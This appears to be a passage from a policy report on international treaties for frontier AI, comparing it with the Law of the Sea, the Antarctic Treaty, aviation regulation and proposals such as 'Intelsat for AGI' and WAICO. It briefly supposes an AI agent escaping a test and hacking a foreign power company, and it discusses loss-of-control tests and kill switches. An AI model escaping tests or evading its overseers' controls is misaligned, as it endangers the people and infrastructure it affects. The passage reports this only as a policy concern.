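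B would also need an urgent order, because a full judgment from ITLOS usually takes about two years. If the two countries hadn't accepted the same court, B would have to request arbitration and give A two weeks to agree on a court for the urgent request. B could then go to ITLOS, which decides in about a month, according to ITLOS's *How to submit a case*, for a total of about six weeks. The Nauru company, which could go straight to the Chamber, waited 43 days.

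Copying a model is much faster. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send in about 27 minutes. An order could still make A's developer withdraw a model hosted on its own computers, but could do almost nothing about weights that were already public.

The court would therefore have to act before release. The treaty could require A to announce its approval 60 days in advance, which would give B time to get an order. It could also let a single judge impose a short pause within a day or two. The Chamber's president did something similar in the Nauru case on 29 June, 24 days after the company filed its claim, by calling on both sides to do nothing that might undermine a later order. The ISA's lawyer replied in a letter dated the same day that the Legal and Technical Commission had been advised to suspend its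 work on the company's contract extension.

Rivals could abuse such a rule to delay each other's products. UNCLOS lets courts dismiss some claims against coastal states early if the claims are baseless or abuse the legal process, and an AI court should have the same power over every claim. A pause also would not stop a thief from copying a model's weights while the judges were deciding.

### Penalties for a state that refuses to comply

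If A ignored the order, the other members would have four main penalties to choose from.

| Penalty | Speed | Cost to those imposing it | Force against a veto-holding power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Days | Very low | Weak |
| Loss of membership rights | Months or years | Low, unless the state stops admitting inspectors | Weak, unless it values the benefits |
| Exclusion from trade in chips or AI services | Weeks, if agreed in advance | High | Potentially strong |
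| Referral to the Security Council | Days to refer, possibly years to act | Low for referral, higher for sanctions | Almost none |

Publicity could embarrass a government that wanted to sell its AI abroad as safe. It would hurt developers more than armies, because developers' customers can go elsewhere.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows the International Seabed Authority to suspend a member's rights for gross and persistent violations, but only after the Seabed Disputes Chamber has confirmed them. An AI body should be able to act faster. It could take away a member's vote and share of any benefits while still requiring that member to admit inspectors. Expelling the member would be a mistake because it would end that duty.

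A ban on chip sales would put more pressure on A, but refusing to sell it 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s would cost the sellers about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices. Other countries would struggle to use this penalty against the United States, since they buy most of their AI chips from American designers. They could refuse to make the chips or supply the machinery, but they would then run short of chips themselves. China is also vulnerable, but the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips, so threatening to withhold them would put little extra pressure on it.

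LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* suggests a way to restore this leverage. The United States would give China equal access to the world's chips if China agreed to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better ones. China would then have something to lose by cheating. The proposal accepts that China might catch up with or overtake the United States, which makes it hard to win support for in Washington. Governments might also use chip access to bargain over unrelated matters. Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page carries a report that the Trump administration significantly relaxed export controls on the United Arab Emirates and that it was unclear what the United States got in return. A treaty would have to stop exporters from making side deals with a country that is being penalised.

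The Security Council has the strongest formal powers, but its five permanent members can veto sanctions against themselves or their allies. Köchler (2026), in *Maritime Order in the Global Era*, blames this on the wording of the UN Charter, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on a peaceful settlement but not from votes on sanctions. In 1986, the United States vetoed a resolution calling for full compliance with an ICJ ruling against it over its support for rebels in Nicaragua. Even without a veto, the Council can be slow. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, but broad sanctions followed only after the country's nuclear test in 2006.

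Ideally, the treaty itself would set the trade penalties, which would start automatically if a state ignored a final ruling. The accused state could not block them with a vote, though exporters might still refuse to carry them out. The United States and China would probably worry more about each other's response than about these penalties. The law of treaties allows a state to suspend its own obligations if another party commits a serious breach, so if one of them trained a forbidden model, the other could soon do the same. That threat needs no court or Security Council vote, but carrying it out would restart the race the treaty was supposed to prevent.

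## Bringing the leading AI powers into the treaty

The United States and China can threaten to suspend a treaty only if both have joined it. The Law of the Sea is a discouraging precedent. Its drafters rewrote the seabed rules largely to bring in the United States, which still has not joined the convention more than thirty years later.

### How UNCLOS won over most industrial states

The conference that opened in December 1973 negotiated the convention as a package, in which each group accepted terms it disliked to get the ones it needed. Naval powers wanted free passage through straits, coastal states wanted control over fish and oil, and developing countries wanted a say in seabed mining. The text was nearly finished when Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 and ordered a review of it. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions.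 The United States voted against it, while Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained.

Reagan accepted most of the convention but not its seabed rules. Besides forced technology transfer, he objected to limits on how much metal companies could produce and to a council on which the United States had no guaranteed seat. A later conference could also have changed the rules for the United States without its consent.

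The convention needed only 60 ratifications, so developing countries could bring it into force without the industrial states. They reached that number in November 1993. But the resulting authority would have had hardly any rich members to pay for it and hardly any companies able to mine. The UN Secretary-General had started informal talks on a compromise in 1990, and these led to the 1994 agreement. The General Assembly adopted it by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions, less than four months before the convention took effect.

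The agreement removed the production limits and the power of the later conference to impose new rules. It reserved a Council seat for the state with the largest economy in 1994, the United States. It also gave each group on the Council a way to block decisions. The large consumers of seabed metals have four seats, and any three of these states can block a decision that every other member supports.

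These concessions brought in most of the countries they were meant for. Germany joined in 1994, Japan, France and China in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention, but ratification requires two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 take part. The Senate's foreign relations committee approved the convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2012, 34 senators said they would oppose it, just enough to block ratification.

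The US Navy and presidents of both parties had supported joining the convention. Opponents disliked paying royalties to an international body and giving it authority over American companies. They also argued that the United States already had the convention's navigation rights, because these had become customary law. This was a fairly good argument, and opponents of an AI treaty could make a similar one, since the United States could benefit from other countries' precautions without joining.

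The 1994 agreement shows AI negotiators the risk of making concessions too early. The reserved seat takes nothing from the other members while the United States stays out, but they gave up technology transfer and production limits permanently, without any commitment from the Senate. An AI treaty could make its concessions to a leading power take effect only when that power ratifies, and let the offer expire if it has not ratified within a few years.

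### Mining under American law

In 1980, during the UNCLOS negotiations, Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. The law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. It disclaims any American sovereignty there and treats mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. NOAA issued four exploration licences in 1984. Lockheed Martin still holds two of them, but nobody has mined commercially under the law.

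On 24 April 2025, President Trump revived the law with an executive order that told officials to speed up licences and permits for mining in international waters. Five days later, the American subsidiary of The Metals Company applied to mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The ISA's Secretary-General and China both objected that no country could authorise this alone. In January 2026, NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. In late November, The Metals Company was still waiting for its permit.

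The Metals Company had spent years working through the ISA. When the mining rules stalled, it could turn to the United States, which had never accepted the ISA's authority. A frontier developer refused a licence under an AI treaty would have the same option if the United States stayed out, and most of the leading developers are already based there.

The convention still gives its members some influence over mining outside it. It bars them from recognising mineral rights acquired in breach of its rules. The Metals Company has worked with a Swiss offshore contractor and a Japanese smelter, and Switzerland and Japan are both members. Their governments could make it harder to mine under an American permit if they were willing to quarrel with the United States. An AI treaty without the United States would similarly depend on the Netherlands, Japan and other chip-supplying countries to put pressure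 on an ally.

American absence did little practical damage to the seabed regime while nobody was ready to mine, but it would damage an AI treaty immediately. Nemitz admired UNCLOS for its wide membership. For limiting frontier training, though, losing one country that has most of the leading developers would matter more than gaining 150 members that have none.

### Atomic energy, Antarctica and the Moon

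The Baruch Plan was the first attempt to put a dangerous technology under an international body. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented it to the UN's atomic energy commission on 14 June 1946. It proposed that an international authority own or manage uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would license and inspect less dangerous work. Once the system was running, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

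The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order five days later. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls, and the veto would stay. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Soviet scientists would have had to stop work and admit foreign inspectors under Baruch's plan, while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge to build more. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Stalin also wanted a bomb, so better sequencing might not have saved Baruch's plan. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect because the Soviet Union did not agree to it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

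The same two rivals did agree on the Antarctic Treaty, thirteen years after Baruch's proposal. Seven of its twelve founders claimed territory, and three of the claims overlapped. Under Article IV, a state that joins neither renounces its own claim nor recognises anyone else's, and nothing it does while the treaty is in force can strengthen a claim. Argentina and Britain could therefore sign without settling their dispute. The superpowers had no military bases in Antarctica to give up, their scientists had just worked together during the International Geophysical Year, and each could inspect the other's stations at any time.

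The Antarctic Treaty took effect in 1961, after all twelve founders had ratified it. Other countries could join later, but they gained a vote only by doing substantial research in Antarctica. There are now nearly 60 parties, 29 of which can vote. China joined in 1983 and got its vote two years later. Malaysia complained for years at the UN that the treaty was a rich countries' club, and then joined in 2011. A treaty that starts with a small group can therefore become widely accepted, although the founders of this one had decades to make the rules before most of the others joined.

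The Moon Agreement needed only five ratifications and took effect in 1984 without the United States or the Soviet Union. It declared the Moon's resources common heritage, and its members agreed to set up a regime for sharing them once mining was about to become feasible. Countries with space programmes would have had to accept limits before anyone had worked out the details, and would have received very little in return. Fewer than 20 states belong to the agreement today. Saudi Arabia left in 2024, after joining the American-led Artemis Accords, which permit companies to extract space resources.

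| Regime | Needed to take effect | What the leading powers would give up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Soviet and American agreement | Bombs, secret programmes and the veto on punishment | No treaty |
| Antarctic Treaty | All twelve founders | Military use and new claims | Both superpowers joined; membership grew |
| Moon Agreement | Any five states | Freedom to decide how to use resources | No leading space power joined |
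| UNCLOS | Any 60 states | Control over mining, and some technology and revenue | Most industrial states joined after the 1994 changes, but not the United States |

The Antarctic Treaty succeeded partly because countries gave up little by demilitarising the continent, which is not the case with AI. Other features of the treaty would be easier to copy. Just as the treaty freezes territorial claims, an AI treaty could say that accepting inspections concedes nothing about Taiwan's status, the legality of export controls or whether AI is common heritage. But a clause cannot freeze a technological lead in the same way, since the leading country keeps its better models and the country behind may want time to catch up.

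The rule for entry into force also needs care. If any 60 states could bring an AI treaty into force, it might begin without the United States and China, the two that matter most. If both had to ratify first, either could block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, neither of which has ratified. An AI treaty could instead bring its duties into force separately, with incident reporting and training for officials beginning at 20 members, and limits on training frontier models binding nobody until both powers had accepted them.

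### A universal treaty or a framework convention

A universal treaty would give every country a voice and leave developers fewer places to avoid its rules. It is the most obvious response to the argument that people exposed to a risk should have a say in it. But UNCLOS took nine years to negotiate because any of the many negotiating groups could hold up the whole package, and frontier AI would change completely in that time. Guterres's 2027 target would be feasible for general duties but very optimistic for rules on inspecting data centres.

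A framework convention is meant to save time by setting out general duties first and leaving details to later protocols. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued for this approach in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024). Jianyun Huang, a Chinese international lawyer, applies it to China's new AI organisation, WAICO, in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). Huang's version of WAICO would set binding safety standards for high-risk civilian AI and monitor whether states followed them. Separate protocols could create a centre for evaluating frontier models and a shared pool of computing power, each with its own voting rules. Advanced countries would pay into a technology transfer fund.

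Framework conventions have a mixed record. States signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed limits on the chemicals destroying it two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. The climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which the United States signed but never ratified. Few companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals, substitutes were being developed, and countries that stayed out of the protocol risked losing trade in the chemicals with its members. Fossil fuels were far harder to replace. As with the ozone-destroying chemicals, few companies make AI chips, but governments have no substitute for frontier models that would give them the same economic and military advantages.

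The leading powers would probably find a framework convention easy to sign, but they could then refuse the protocol that mattered. Huang's advice to let obligations grow as consensus permits doesn't solve this. It would help if the convention set a date for a first protocol on frontier training and made access to chips depend on joining it.

### An organisation led by the European Union

In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025), Bayer wants the EU to start an organisation of states, companies, researchers and civil society groups without waiting for a universal treaty. The organisation would deal only with catastrophic risks, and would exclude privacy and bias because countries disagree too much about them. Bayer thinks the EU could attract wider trust than the United States, which has lost credibility in international forums,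 or China, whose model of governance faces ideological resistance.

Enforcement would rely on application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other companies' software uses a hosted model. Developers would register APIs for high-risk models, possibly under an internet domain called ".aiapi". Developers that broke the organisation's principles could lose their registration or access keys. A rapid-response unit could meet within hours, much faster than most intergovernmental councils.

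Registering APIs is a sensible way to control customers' access to a model, but it would come late, because a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without offering an API. People can also use open-weight models without one. Bayer acknowledges that closed systems and unregistered APIs limit her proposal. Someone would also have to enforce registration. The EU could require it for sales in its own market, but Bayer's organisation would then depend on state coercion more than she suggests. Equal representation for companies would bring back the conflicts of interest that an independent body is supposed to avoid.

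### "Intelsat for AGI"

A more radical proposal is for governments to build the most advanced AI together. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) calls this project "Intelsat for AGI". The note defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States held about 61 per cent of it at first, and its share fell as other countries joined and used the system more.

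The AI project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They already share intelligence or supply essential parts of the chip industry. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members could not train a model outside the project using more than 10^27 operations without approval and oversight. Other countries that accepted this limit and didn't attack members would be "in good standing" and receive a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

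| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Suppose 190 countries with 8.2 billion people were in good standing. They would share half of the 10 per cent equally, or about 0.0263 per cent each, and the other half in proportion to population. Fiji, with about 930,000 people, would get another 0.0006 per cent from the second half, for a total of roughly 0.027 per cent. If the project made a profit of $100 billion, Fiji would receive about $27 million, or $29 per person. India would receive about $917 million, or 63 cents per person.

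The money could be valuable to Fiji, but Fiji would gain little influence. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would get a seat on the board. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. One per cent of that is $10 billion, more than Fiji's economy produces in a year. India's free share would be just below 1 per cent, so even India would have to invest to get a seat.

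Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, while companies and individuals would have no votes. With 52 per cent, the United States could settle ordinary matters alone, and the other countries could never outvote it. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. If countries held all the shares and could vote them, the United States and the other eight founders would together have 67 per cent, just enough.

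The two-thirds rule might not check American power at the start. The 23 per cent would go on sale in stages, and before any of it was sold, the American 52 percentage points would make up 67.5 per cent of the 77 issued. If votes were counted only on issued shares, the United States could then make major decisions alone. It could also do so if companies bought the whole 23 per cent, because their shares carry no votes.

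As a further safeguard in Forethought's summary, two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must also agree to major decisions. The note's draft treaty omits this rule but would need it, since otherwise the allies might be paying for a project they could not restrain. Forethought would also give every founder's leadership a kill switch for the data centres and split the encrypted model weights among the founders, if engineers can make this work. Half the data centres would be in the United States, so the allies would need confidence that American forces could not disable the switches.

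The United States might join to share the cost, recruit foreign talent and secure its chip supply. Its allies could also press it to join by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines. Forethought admits that many such demands look unlikely now, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all power to whoever built it first.

China is a much bigger problem for the plan. The founders would invite it to join, and they would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. But China would have to stop independent frontier training and buy a minority stake in a project that the United States largely controlled. The Soviet Union had similar reasons to reject the Baruch Plan. It also stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A second satellite network could operate without much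 danger, but a race between two blocs to build AGI would defeat the plan's purpose.

Forethought presents the design tentatively and prefers it to a UN project partly because it seems more feasible. But the design would sacrifice independence for feasibility, since the body would profit from the technology it regulated and one government would hold most of the votes.

### What states have agreed to so far

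The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected the idea of an international body governing AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, which is purely advisory.

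China has meanwhile created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). By early August, the membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* had grown to 37 countries: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list does not include the United States, India or any EU member.

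The World AI Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members by 9 November, according to Cao and Sun's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). China had become the first to ratify three days earlier. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) notes that China's legislature passed a law on Antarctic activities at the same meeting as the ratification.

WAICO's agreement is much weaker than Huang's design. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that it covers only civilian AI. The organisation will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help them build expertise, and coordinate their rules and technical standards. The functions he lists don't include licensing developers or inspecting data centres. WAICO has a Council and a Secretariat, and companies may contribute money if the Council approves.

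The Council will try to decide by consensus and, if that fails, can vote by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. With three members, two would make a quorum, so two governments could take decisions for a world organisation. Magliveras is right to worry about this, although it matters less because the decisions can't restrict anyone.

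WAICO could still become influential, because poor countries may adopt Chinese technical standards along with Chinese training and equipment. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, considers this an open question. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Guterres attended the launch and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. For now, WAICO gives the Global South more of what it wants from AI governance than any American proposal does, but it doesn't restrain China, its founder.

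The first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law in their statements. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights, nor did the developing countries and China in their joint statement. Delegations agreed more readily on wider access to AI, and offered few ideas about where states should deal with threats to peace and security. A July 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly's terms of reference limited the Dialogue to non-military AI, which may have left less room to discuss those threats.

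The Dialogue's co-chairs published an 18-page summary in September, and its next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes ambitious agreements hard to reach. The paper identifies child protection as a recurring theme. Cooperation on that could build useful habits, but would not bring the Dialogue much closer to regulating frontier training.

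The forum between the United States and China is the smallest, and its members have the most power. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), calls it a dialogue on AI. The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "AI" and prefers "super intelligence", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

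A communication channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, even though neither side promised to limit any model. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's systems, Beijing would want to know quickly whether it was under attack. Washington would have a good reason to explain, even if it did not trust China on any other matter.

### Whether rivals would bind themselves

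The usual objection to an AI treaty is that rivals will not accept limits on a technology that could decide which of them dominates. Supporters reply that a shared danger can make them want limits. A simple example shows when this happens.

Suppose two rival countries would each lose 1,000 units in a catastrophe. A country gains 15 by overtaking its rival and loses 15 by falling behind. Assume the risk of catastrophe is zero if both hold back, 2 per cent if one races and 3 per cent if both race. A country that races alone gains 15 but has an expected loss of 20 from the 2 per cent risk, which leaves it with −5. The table gives the result for one country.

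| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −35 |
| Race | −5 | −30 |

In this case each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. A treaty with good inspections could raise both countries' payoffs from −30 to 0, and neither would then want to cheat. If the risks are ten times smaller, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 13, so each country would break the treaty if it could get away with it. The objection is therefore strong if leaders think catastrophe is very unlikely, and much weaker if they take the danger seriously.

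Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi has taken a more measured tone and said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump's view could change, but more alarming evidence would not necessarily make a treaty easier to reach, because evidence that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous also makes the lead look more valuable. If overtaking the rival were worth 50 in the example instead of 15, racing would again be the better choice, even at the higher risk.

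Nuclear history supports both sides. The Baruch Plan failed in 1946 even though the United States and the Soviet Union knew what an atomic bomb could do. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when each could destroy the other's cities, they agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and a partial ban on nuclear tests in August. They then wrote most of the NPT together while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. Fear helped once both were vulnerable, and they chose limits that left neither far behind. The test ban covered explosions that each could detect from outside the other's territory, and allowed underground tests to continue.

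Loss of control is probably the best subject for a first agreement between the United States and China. A country may think that a stronger cyberweapon is worth some risk, but an AI system that ignores its own government gives that government no advantage. Both countries could promise not to train systems that fail agreed tests of control, without restricting most other competition. The hard cases would be systems that only one of the countries believed were controllable. Engineers from both countries would have to agree on the tests before either had such a system, because a country that already had one would have a strong reason to insist that it was safe.

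## One central agency or several institutions

Even if the United States and China agreed on tests for loss of control, someone would have to run them, keep the results and act when a model failed. States could give these jobs to one agency, together with licensing, inspection and benefit sharing, or divide them among several institutions. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares the two approaches using the history of trade, environmental and other treaties. It treats centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade has a dominant organisation, the World Trade Organization (WTO), whereas hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

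### The case for a single agency

Separate institutions can undo each other's work. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged companies to replace the chemicals it banned with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly three decades to correct this. Cihon and colleagues point out that no authority could settle conflicts between environmental treaties. Something similar could easily happen with AI if a development bank paid for data centres in a country that a safety body wanted to cut off from advanced chips.

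A single agency also makes it clear who is responsible. Suppose an AI agent built in one country breaks into a hospital's computers in another through a server in a third. Without a single agency, a safety institute, a police network and a telecommunications agency could each assume that one of the others was investigating.

A single agency would save small states money and staff. If sending two officials to a meeting cost $12,000 and each body met twice a year, a country would pay $24,000 a year to attend the meetings of one body and $120,000 to attend those of five. With five bodies, the same two officials would also have to master five agendas, and the bodies would compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

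A single agency makes forum shopping harder, because a government or company can't take an issue to whichever institution suits it best. Forum shopping mostly helps the powerful. When developing countries wanted the UN Conference on Trade and Development to deal with intellectual property, richer states moved the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and later to the WTO. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States led most successful moves of this kind. But forum shopping can also rescue a stalled negotiation. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN process and got a ban through a separate treaty, which they could not have done if one agency had controlled the subject. A single agency also can't stop a powerful state from staying out. The United States, for example, has remained outside the International Seabed Authority (ISA) and has its own seabed mining law.

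### Slow negotiations and early mistakes

Negotiations among many countries are slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a cut of 38 per cent. The later talks also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of countries doesn't explain the whole difference. Cihon and colleagues add that treaties on new technologies are especially hard to negotiate when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments, both of which are true of AI.

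States could wait until they understand the technology better, but the UN's panel has warned that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to be used, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). If they write the rules early, they will get some wrong, as the drafters of the Law of the Sea did with payments for mining. Cihon and colleagues call a badly designed central body "a fate worse than fragmentation". A mistake in a central treaty affects every member, and the countries that benefit from it may refuse to correct it. A weak agency can also block a better one, because governments can say that an agency for the subject already exists.

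They don't think central bodies have to be this rigid. A treaty can expire unless members renew it, require them to renegotiate it regularly, or start with a few subjects and add others later. Another solution comes from civil aviation, where the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, can adopt technical standards by a two-thirds vote. These take effect unless a majority of member states object. An AI treaty could likewise fix the agency's purpose and voting rules while letting its council change compute thresholds and safety tests. This would make the agency much faster but would also give its council more power.

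### Jobs that don't fit together

Proposals for AI bodies have multiplied. Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 of them in *International AI Institutions* and sorted them into seven models:

- building scientific consensus
- building political consensus and setting norms
- coordinating policy and regulation
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- preventing instability and responding to emergencies
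- carrying out joint research
- distributing benefits and access

They also found 35 existing or past institutions often cited as examples, and suggested 24 more. Nemitz's Law of the Sea model appears under coordination, and the many versions of an "IAEA for AI" appear under enforcement. Most proposals are vague about the features that would make the institution work, which makes it easy to add another function without asking whether the same staff could perform it.

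*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutions. The group that wrote it included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

| Institution | What it would do | Examples it draws on | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement about opportunities and risks | The UN climate panel | Little research to review; political pressure |
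| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, the IAEA | Keeping up with the technology; persuading states to take part |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it | The vaccine alliance Gavi, the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous abilities; poor infrastructure in many countries |
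| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research on a large scale | The physics laboratory CERN | Getting access to models; taking researchers away from developers |

The Collaborative and the Governance Organization would be hard to combine. The Collaborative succeeds when many people use powerful models, while the Governance Organization may have to keep the same dual-use models from spreading. A single agency doing both jobs would also be judging the safety of its own product.

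Ho and colleagues suggest that access to the Collaborative's models could reward states for accepting regulation. That could work, but it would turn a development programme into a means of punishment. A country whose regulator failed an audit might lose a model that its clinics relied on. The agency could avoid this by guaranteeing access to basic health and education services and using only the most advanced models as a reward.

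Combining science and enforcement in one agency would also cause problems. Oweke describes the relationship between science and policy as a "fragile equilibrium", in which scientists need freedom from political influence and governments need assessments they can use. If a finding by the Commission automatically tightened the limits on training, governments would fight over the wording of its reports. Developers would also be reluctant to show unfinished models to safety researchers if the researchers' own agency could use their findings to refuse a licence.

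Ho and colleagues suggest pairing the Commission with the Safety Project, because people who review research could also carry some out. They also think the Collaborative could grow into a Safety Project. Knowledge and access could therefore share an institution more easily than either could share one with enforcement. States have already separated scientific assessment from regulation by giving the UN's scientific panel no regulatory powers.

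### Power in a few hands

An agency that licensed every frontier model, tracked every large cluster of chips and ran the best models itself would be extraordinarily powerful, and some people have proposed one. Maas and Villalobos cite a plan by Turchin and colleagues for a UN-backed agency "functionally equivalent to a world government" to contain AI. They also describe Miotti's plan for a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility, with large training runs banned everywhere else.

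A director, a few officials or one dominant government could use a central agency for their own ends. They might approve friendly countries' projects, delay everyone else's, or keep the most capable model for themselves. Maas and Villalobos report a related criticism from Howard, who argues that central control over frontier AI would have illiberal effects. It would favour laboratories that are already powerful and anyone willing to steal their models, while law-abiding people would have no comparable system to defend themselves with.

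An agency can also become too influential without anyone abusing its power. Cihon and colleagues describe how the WTO became so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. If an AI agency controlled access to chips, then health ministries and universities might similarly avoid useful projects that its officials could dislike.

Supporters of an agency can reply that a few companies and two governments already hold most of this power, and that most of the world has no vote over any of them. This is a good reply if the agency takes power from those companies and governments. If the same two governments controlled the agency, it would only give their dominance a legal basis.

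The danger also depends on the kind of power an agency has. An agency that can refuse a licence can do a lot of economic damage, but if it owns no frontier model, it can't use one to spy on opponents or plan a cyberattack. The most important safeguard is therefore to keep the body that issues licences from running frontier models.

### The civil aviation model

A central body can have much less power if it supervises governments instead of companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) adapts this idea mainly from aviation. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports and publishes the results, but it cannot ground a plane. National governments enforce the standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in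 the United States. Shipping works similarly, since ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that break international standards.

Under one proposal for AI, an International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify each state whose laws and regulators met them. The standards might require national licences for models trained with more than 10^24 operations, companies that train with large amounts of computing power, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would adjust these thresholds as methods changed. A small country without AI experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf, but only the country could punish them.

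Certified states would then refuse imports of products with uncertified AI anywhere in their supply chains, and could stop exporting chips to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. This is clever because governments usually have to decide to punish a rule-breaker, and each would rather leave it to the others. With the restrictions already in every member's law, governments would have to make an effort to avoid imposing them.

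Seabed-style licensing works differently because the international body rules on each company's project.

| | Seabed-style licences for companies | Aviation-style certificates for states |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | International staff examine each developer's plans and test results | International auditors examine laws and regulators, while developers' secrets mostly stay at home |
| Speed | Each large training run waits for an international decision | National regulators decide, but auditors may take years to notice a bad one |
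| Incentives | One developer loses permission | A whole country loses trade, including its careful developers |

Suppose ten countries host 20 frontier developers, and each developer plans four large training runs a year. Under seabed-style licensing, an international council would have to decide 80 cases a year. If auditors instead visited each country's regulator every two years, they would make only five visits a year and could examine each one in depth. National regulators can also react quickly. In 2015, after a Russian charter plane from Sharm el-Sheikh crashed in the Sinai, Britain stopped flights to and from the airport without waiting for an ICAO ruling.

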